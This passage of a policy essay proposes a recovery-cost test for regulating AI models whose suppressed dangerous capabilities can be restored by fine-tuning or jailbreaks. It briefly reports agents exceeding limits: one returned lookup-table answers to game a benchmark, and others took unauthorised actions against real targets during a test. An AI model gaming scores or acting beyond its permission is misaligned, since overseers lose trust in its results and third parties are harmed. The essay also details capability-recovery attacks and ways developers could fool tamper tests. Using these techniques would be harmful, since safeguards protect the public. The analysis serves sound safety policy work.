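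The improvement was modest, and it wasn't statistically significant on viruses outside the fine-tuning data. Righetti and colleagues think the misuse risk is low because better public models exist. But Claude Code did most of the difficult work and never refused. A regulator who exempts a model because few people know how to restore its abilities would have to check regularly whether an AI agent could do it for people who don't.

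### Who would bear the burden

Open-weight developers would lose most from a rule that counts suppressed capabilities. A hosted model and an open-weight model might refuse the same requests, but only the hosted model's refusals would withstand the tests appropriate to how it is released. The signatories of the open letter warn that "premature restrictions" would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They add that start-ups, universities and public institutions depend on models they can adapt without paying for the most advanced ones.

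They also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' models. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos considers this argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

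The argument about defenders is much stronger for software than for biology. Companies can distribute a security fix in days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects defence against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case, while an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might need only widely available materials.

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities, which would spare most small developers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if testing slowed its open-weight competitors, but the idea makes sense whoever proposes it. A small company that adapts someone else's model could also rely on the original developer's tests, unless it adds dangerous data or skills. Open and hosted models would still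 be treated differently, but this reflects a real difference in what outsiders can do with them.

Another danger is that only law-abiding developers would comply. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but people could still download the weights. CEPS and MacCarthy would both put obligations on the platforms that distribute models, and MacCarthy would include cloud companies. These obligations wouldn't stop someone who already has a copy. They could work better for the largest models, because few people can run a model with trillions of parameters without renting chips.

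### Vague wording and criminal penalties

In Reason magazine in November 2026, Del Schlangen criticised the Sanders and Casar bill for banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence or any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Criminal penalties would apply to both reckless and intentional violations.

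One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have.

This is a strong objection to the bill, but only part of it applies to suppressed capabilities. No test of a model can settle whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, because that is a prediction about future technology. But testers can determine, within the limits of their methods, whether someone can restore a named skill with $1,000 and public data. A stated budget, a list of attacks and a pass mark would make a phrase such as "could be modified" much clearer. Legislators could also reserve criminal penalties for developers who knew their model had failed a test and released it anyway.

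### If the ability is available elsewhere

Some sceptics accept that suppressed abilities can return but think this matters little if attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere. The danger a release adds to existing ones is usually called marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers this risk minimal when a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise finds safety frameworks most useful when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

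#### Rebuilding a tool from its description

An attacker might not need the original model. In *ReproBAIT*, a study by AISI and SecureBio, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three biological AI tools. The agents had no internet access. They had the training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one main function, as a percentage of the original's score.

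| Tool | Result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | All four agents averaged 99–102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | The best attempt reached 112.5%, and agents given the full paper averaged 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | $31.24 |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool by concentrating on the one measure that counted. For RFdiffusion3, one agent got high scores by returning known protein structures from a lookup table, without training a working model. The time limit may have been too short for this tool, since its published training code also scored zero after 12 hours.

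Withholding details made little difference. Giving the agents the full paper raised their average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%, and didn't help on the molecule tool. The agents may have remembered some of the details from training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 on the molecule tool.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concludes that keeping a tool private adds little protection against misuse if an agent can rebuild its main function for $13. But the experiment covers only part of what the tools do, and the agents started with the right data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that retraining AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, could now cost as little as $50,000, while the data behind it cost about $12 billion to produce. A capability that depends on restricted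 data is therefore much harder to obtain than the price of computation suggests.

A coding agent can act as a safeguard by refusing the task, as Claude Fable 5 did when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried it. But two of the agents that accepted, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are open-weight models, so an attacker could choose one that nobody can withdraw.

#### A lead of a few months

For language models, the alternative is usually the next open-weight release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer gap for cyberattack skill.

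A closed developer's safeguards may therefore keep a capability from becoming widely available for only a few months. CEPS considers this delay useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, as long as those defenders include more than the largest companies. How much the delay helps depends on the danger. A few months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

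It is unclear how much harm would follow if the window closed early. Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, cyberattacks would have increased but the level of risk would not have changed suddenly. He noted that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level of capability, with little visible effect after a month. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

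One reason for concern is that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). An attacker would still need to lure people to a malicious website. The evidence so far fits Lambert's view that open weights speed up an existing problem, but a few months is a short time to judge.

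#### Choosing a fair comparison

The argument from availability works only if attackers can use the alternative. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model and points out that a rival's hosted model has the same biology skills. If the rival's classifiers block dangerous questions, those skills aren't available to most attackers. The developer should treat safeguards the same way for both models and compare what an attacker could get from each, after any tampering that its release allows.

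Comparisons with competitors can also lower every developer's standards to those of the most careless one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that some companies' policies let them reduce their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this kind of comparison "a moving target" and reports that within weeks of an open-weight release justified this way, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models without comparable evaluations.

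Small increases in capability can add up to cross a threshold even when each release follows the rules. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a dangerous task, the threshold is 60, and regulators allow any release that adds no more than 5 points. Four successive releases could then reach the threshold by adding 5 points each. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore calls for setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring what a release adds.

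The availability of a capability elsewhere is a good reason to relax a duty that would no longer prevent anything, such as a ban on publishing a capability that everyone already has. But it isn't evidence that the model lacks the capability. A regulator should record the capability as present and then decide separately whether restricting this model would still help.

### Different bars for different duties

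The three positions are easier to reconcile if the standard depends on what follows from a finding. A duty to run tests costs far less than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. Let $p$ be the probability that attackers could recover a dangerous capability, $H$ the harm that the duty would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of the duty. The duty is worth imposing when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose the harm would cost $1 billion, testing costs $1 million, and a ban would forfeit $200 million in benefits. A ban is justified only if the probability of harm is above 20%. Testing is justified above 0.1% if it would always prevent the harm, or above 0.2% if it would find the problem only half the time. The real numbers are very uncertain, but the difference in cost is large enough that one standard is unlikely to suit both a testing requirement and a ban.

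Amodei's proposals make a similar distinction. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that he wants mandatory third-party testing but would let the government block only models that "present unacceptable risks".

A plausible suspicion that a capability is recoverable should be enough to justify testing for it. Training computation can help identify which models to test, but it isn't sufficient on its own. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs. Strong general abilities, or a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous skill, should also prompt a test.

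Testing has its own risks, especially when safeguards are off. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. More testing would therefore require better containment.

Regulators setting security duties should count suppressed capabilities as present and assume a well-funded thief, since the developer can protect the weights without withdrawing the product from honest users.

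A ban on release needs stronger evidence, namely a demonstration that a realistic attacker could restore the capability and that the result would go well beyond what attackers can already get. Regulators should still require less evidence to ban the publication of weights than to ban a hosted product, because they can later withdraw a hosted product they wrongly allowed. When the evidence on an open-weight release is unclear, regulators could delay publication while testing continues. A delay of a few weeks harms the developer far less than a permanent ban, and the developer can still publish if the tests go well.

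## Writing the rule and applying it to four models

A rule can set a different bar for each duty by stating how much an attacker could spend. Let $S(m, B)$ be the best score that model $m$ reaches on a dangerous task after changes costing at most $B$:

$$S(m,B) = \max_{a \,:\, \text{cost}(a) \leq B} s(m,a)$$

Here $a$ is an attack, which may combine prompts, added tools and changes to the weights, and $s(m,a)$ is the model's score after that attack. The capability counts as present if $S(m,B) \geq T$, where $T$ is the pass mark. The recovery cost is the smallest budget $B$ that meets this condition. This is one workable wording of the stated-budget reading, not settled law.

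The test does not distinguish between an attack that restores old knowledge and one that teaches the model something new, because the resulting model is equally dangerous. But the budget has to stay below the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

### A budget for each kind of access

What an attacker can change depends on their access to the model, so one budget won't suit every release. The EU's code of practice similarly requires tests to match the model's expected use and the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The amounts in this table are illustrative.

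| Access | What testers may change | Budget | Duty if the score reaches the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Prompts | $10,000 | Strengthen the safeguards before customers use the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Prompts, and training examples that get through the developer's screening | $10,000 | Strengthen the safeguards and the screening |
| Published weights | Anything | $100,000 | Delay or cancel publication |
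| Stolen weights | Anything | $1 million | Protect the weights against theft |

The budget for hosted models is the lowest because the developer can close accounts and repair safeguards once it notices an attack. Testers should still be free to practise on other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may find weaknesses in a closed model by working on similar open-weight ones, where the closed model's provider can't monitor them.

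The $1 million budget roughly matches the resources of the thieves that the code of practice tells developers to plan for. The same group could download published weights for free and spend all its money on fine-tuning. If only the attackers' means mattered, the budget for published weights should be at least as high. It is lower because cancelling a release burdens honest users much more than guarding a file does. A regulator who worries most about one wealthy group restoring a capability and sharing the result should raise the budget for published weights.

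None of these budgets applies to the duty to test, because a regulator can't know the recovery cost before someone has measured it.

### What counts as a cost

The cost of undoing a filter should include data and skill as well as computation. The filter on the 3-billion-parameter protein model (up to $79 to undo) and the filter of O'Brien and colleagues (about $50 for one fine-tuning run) look about equally weak if only computation is counted. But the second attack may also need texts that cost tens of thousands of dollars, while the first uses public data. If the attack on the protein model also took 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, it would cost about $4,100 in total, still far less than the other attack might.

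Adding these costs into one total is cruder than weighing them case by case, as American courts do for guns, but it lets a developer know before publishing a model whether a capability will count as present.

A definition of "readily" that ATF proposed for its gun rules, which Small Arms Review reproduces, lets a process qualify even if it isn't the most efficient one available. The test is similar in this respect, because any attack within the budget that brings $S(m,B)$ to the pass mark is enough to count the capability as present. Testers don't have to find the most efficient attack.

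The rule should count anything publicly available as free, including training sets, attack software and altered copies of the model itself. Skill is harder to price, and it is getting cheaper as coding agents take over more of the work, so a rule that assumed a specialist's wages would overstate the cost.

The rule should also account for repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that it would solve 75% of them if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computers could make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably couldn't. If the rule left out the number of attempts, one tester could report the score after a single try and another the score after hundreds.

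### Who has to prove what

A developer who claims to have removed a capability should have to prove it, because the developer has the best evidence. The European Commission already expects the same of providers who contest a model's classification. Under a recovery-cost test, the developer would have to show that the model stays below the pass mark after the attacks listed in the rule.

A developer might prefer to prove that the weights contain no information about the dangerous subject, which is how Deeb and Roger defined removal. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this wouldn't be enough. The paper constructs a simple model whose internal states contain no information about the right answers, but which learns them in a single training step. Measures of information describe only the current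 weights, while the speed of recovery depends on how the model's outputs respond when someone changes those weights. That response can differ greatly between two models with equal information.

The reverse can happen in a toy model analysed by Rosati and colleagues, which trains on one harmful example among many harmless ones. If the harmful example comes early, later training weakens its effect and recovery takes longer, although anyone who inspects the final weights can still read off the example exactly. In experiments on a language model with 160 million parameters, recovery also tended to take longer when the target material came earlier in training. The one-step model and the toy model are mathematical constructions, not realistic products, but a single counterexample is enough to rule out a certificate based on information alone, so a rule should require attack results.

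The burden should move to the regulator only for a permanent ban on publication, which should require a demonstrated attack within the budget.

### When to test again

A fixed budget buys more each year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that hardware costs for AI fall by about 30% a year. Suppose a capability costs $C$ to recover today, all of it computation, and only hardware gets cheaper. The cost then drops to the budget $B$ after

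$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(1/0.7)}$$

years. With a budget of $100,000, a model that costs $200,000 to restore stays outside the rule for 1.9 years. A model that costs $120,000 stays outside for only six months.

A regulator could therefore schedule the next test according to the margin by which the model passed. To measure that margin, testers have to continue past the budget, perhaps to twice its level. Better attack methods will usually shorten the time between tests, so even a model that passed by a wide margin should probably be retested within a year.

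*The Open-Weight Paradox* also cites much steeper falls in the price of running models, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task. Those figures track the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance, so they include gains from smaller and better models as well as from cheaper chips. They therefore overstate how quickly an attack on one particular model gets cheaper.

### Four models under three readings

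The pass marks below are illustrative, except the one for gpt-oss, which is OpenAI's own "High" level. Fable 5 has two rows because its customers and a thief would have different access.

| Model | Pass mark | Normal use | Best prompting | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after unlearning with RMU | 0.50 on WMDP biology | Absent (0.26) | Absent (0.34) | Present (0.57) |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion parameters | The unfiltered model's score on viral proteins | Absent | Absent, though hardly tested | Present, for $47–79 of computation |
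| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's High level | Absent | Absent | Absent, even for an attacker with millions of dollars |
| Fable 5, hosted | Half of Mythos 5's score on hacking tasks | Absent | Absent so far | Absent so far, at $10,000 |
| Fable 5, stolen weights | The same | Probably present | Present | Present |

#### Llama-3-8B after unlearning

The unlearned Llama model is the clearest case for looking beyond prompts, because restoring its capability cost so little. If the best attack by Che and colleagues took 50 fine-tuning steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens, it used about 8 × 10^16 operations, which would cost 26 cents at the chip prices used for the protein model. Any plausible tampering budget would exceed that, so the model would not be exempt.

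The pass mark matters more than the budget here. None of the eleven attacks scored above 0.57, so with a pass mark of 0.60 the model would have counted as lacking the capability on all three readings. Longer fine-tuning would probably have brought the score closer to the original model's 0.70. A tester who finds a model just below the mark after such a low-budget attack should therefore continue with a larger budget.

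#### The filtered protein model

The best-prompting reading barely applies to the protein model, which fills in missing amino acids and doesn't take instructions. Maiwald and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and think cheaper attacks may exist, including some that don't change the weights. On the stated-budget reading, the model counts as having the capability at any budget above $79 plus the cost of the work. The ability to predict the effects of mutations costs less to recover, about $16–23.

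Recovery slightly worsened predictions on non-viral proteins. In a smaller model with 650 million parameters, fine-tuning closed a gap in prediction error of 0.36–0.44 nats on viral proteins and raised the error on non-viral ones by only 0.011–0.026 nats. That increase is too small for a developer to argue that the restored model no longer works.

The weak point of this classification is the pass mark. Matching the unfiltered model shows that the filter has been undone, but the unfiltered model may not be dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has yet built benchmarks that connect scores like these to biological risk. Until those benchmarks exist, a regulator can measure how hard it is to undo such a filter but has no sound basis for choosing $T$.

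#### gpt-oss

A model can lose its safeguards and still stay below a threshold, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did. It stayed below High in OpenAI's worst-case test, and because a larger budget can never lower $S(m,B)$, it also lacks the capability on the other two readings.

This classification depends on which test the regulator uses. On written questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. On a test that involved finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it stayed below the expert baseline of 54% even after fine-tuning. If the pass mark were expert level, gpt-oss would count as capable on the written questions but not on the protocols. OpenAI's High level concerns meaningful help to novices, which depends on several skills together. A regulator who adopted that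 level would have to specify how to combine scores from different tests.

The finding also dates from August 2025, so under a rule with yearly retesting it would have lapsed.

#### Fable 5

The pass mark refers to Mythos 5 because Mythos 5 runs the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Outside researchers had spent 1,000 hours looking for one. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $100,000, ten times the illustrative budget for hosted models. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress in a brief test, so this evidence supports at most a finding of "absent so far".

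An average score can also hide a serious jailbreak. A technique that unlocked only one dangerous behaviour would barely raise Fable 5's average over a range of tasks, so the system would stay below the pass mark even if that behaviour could do great harm on its own. A rule should set a separate pass mark for each of the most dangerous tasks.

Someone who stole the weights could run them without the classifiers at no extra cost. Under the illustrative rule, Anthropic would have to protect the weights against a well-funded thief and couldn't publish them, but customers could use the hosted product with its existing safeguards. The two findings are consistent because a thief and a customer have different access to the model.

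### The protein model's recovery as a share of its training

The protein model shows how far a recovery can fall below the one-third line that EU guidance uses for outside modifiers. It has about 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens, so its training took roughly

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations} = 5{,}700 \text{ exaFLOPs}$$

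Recovering its ability to fill in amino acids in viral proteins took 14–24 exaFLOPs. As a share of the original training, that is

$$\frac{14}{5{,}700} \approx 0.25\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{24}{5{,}700} \approx 0.42\%$$

Counting tokens gives the same result. The model recovered between steps 3,000 and 5,000 of fine-tuning. At 262,144 tokens per step, that is 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens, or 0.25–0.42% of 315 billion.

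A third of the original training would take 1,900 exaFLOPs, about 80 times the upper estimate for recovery, and would cost about $6,200 at the same chip prices. Training the whole model again without the filter would cost about $19,000, not counting staff and failed runs. A budget of $100,000 is therefore too high for this model, because an attacker with that much money wouldn't need the filtered version. The budget should stay below $19,000, and any amount between the price of recovery and $19,000 gives the same result.

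The EU's line wouldn't apply to this model in any case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The protein model used about an eighteenth of that amount and produces none of these outputs. The comparison shows only what a rule based on the share of computation would miss if lawmakers extended it to biological models.

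### A model clause

The details that change most often, such as budgets and lists of attacks, belong in schedules that a regulator can revise without new legislation. The clause itself can be short:

> 1. A model has a listed capability if it reaches the pass mark under an attack within the budget for its form of access.
> 2. The cost of an attack includes computation, data and labour at current prices. Publicly available material, including altered copies of the model, costs nothing.
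> 3. A safeguard lowers the score only if an attacker with that form of access cannot remove or evade it within the budget.
> 4. A developer who claims that a model lacks a listed capability must prove it against the scheduled attacks and any others the regulator chooses. The regulator must demonstrate a successful attack to ban publication permanently.
> 5. A finding expires after 12 months, or sooner if the developer widens access or someone publishes a cheaper attack.
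> 6. No budget may exceed the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

Point 3 adapts the Bureau of Industry and Security's secure-mechanism test for dormant encryption. Here, a safeguard is secure if breaking it would take more than the budget allows. A classifier can meet that standard on a hosted model but never on published weights.

The clause deliberately doesn't require proof that the capability existed before the attack, which would take a control model. It also doesn't exempt capabilities that attackers can get elsewhere, because that availability should affect only the choice of remedy.

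### How a developer could game it

A developer can make a model look harder to restore without removing anything from it. Language models decide which earlier tokens matter by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. If the developer multiplies all the weights behind the queries by some number $\alpha$ and divides those behind the keys by the same number, the product stays the same:

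$$(\alpha q) \cdot (k/\alpha) = q \cdot k$$

The model's answers therefore don't change. But fine-tuning adjusts queries and keys separately, and the rescaling changes how strongly each adjustment affects the result. Rosati and colleagues tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues, using 293 small training updates on the WMDP biology questions:

| Model | Rescaling ($\alpha$) | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy on other questions |
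|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered one, although it still had everything it had learned about hazardous biology. A developer could rescale a model in a single pass over the relevant weights, without training or data. Testers can respond with as little effort by trying several values of $\alpha$ before they fine-tune, so the schedule of attacks should require this step.

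Rosati and colleagues also infer that filtering may give little or no protection once testers allow for rescaling, but their evidence for this is thinner. They made only three runs at each setting, and their attack used 293 updates, far fewer than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used. The rescaled filtered model also finished six points below the unfiltered one on questions outside the training set, though with so few runs that gap could be chance.

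A developer could also get around the clause by dividing a release into harmless-looking parts. It could publish a core model without its virology module and let the module appear later under another company's name, or publish a filtered model first and the missing texts afterwards. Point 2 would count the missing part as free once it was published, but people would already have the weights. The test before release should therefore include everything the developer has published or plans to publish, and everything its partners plan to publish with its help.

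Developers also have a reason to exaggerate the price of an attack. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a developer could cite that figure as the price of the data an attacker needs. Testers should first try to restore the capability with public text, and count the cost of expert data only if that fails. The regulator should also keep some test questions private, because a developer could otherwise unlearn the answers to the published questions and leave the model's other knowledge of the subject intact.

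Finally, the version testers see may differ from the one the public gets. For published weights, the regulator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it tested and compare it with that of the file people download. A hosted product is harder to check, because a developer could tighten its filters during the test and relax them afterwards. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts would detect the cruder attempts to do this.
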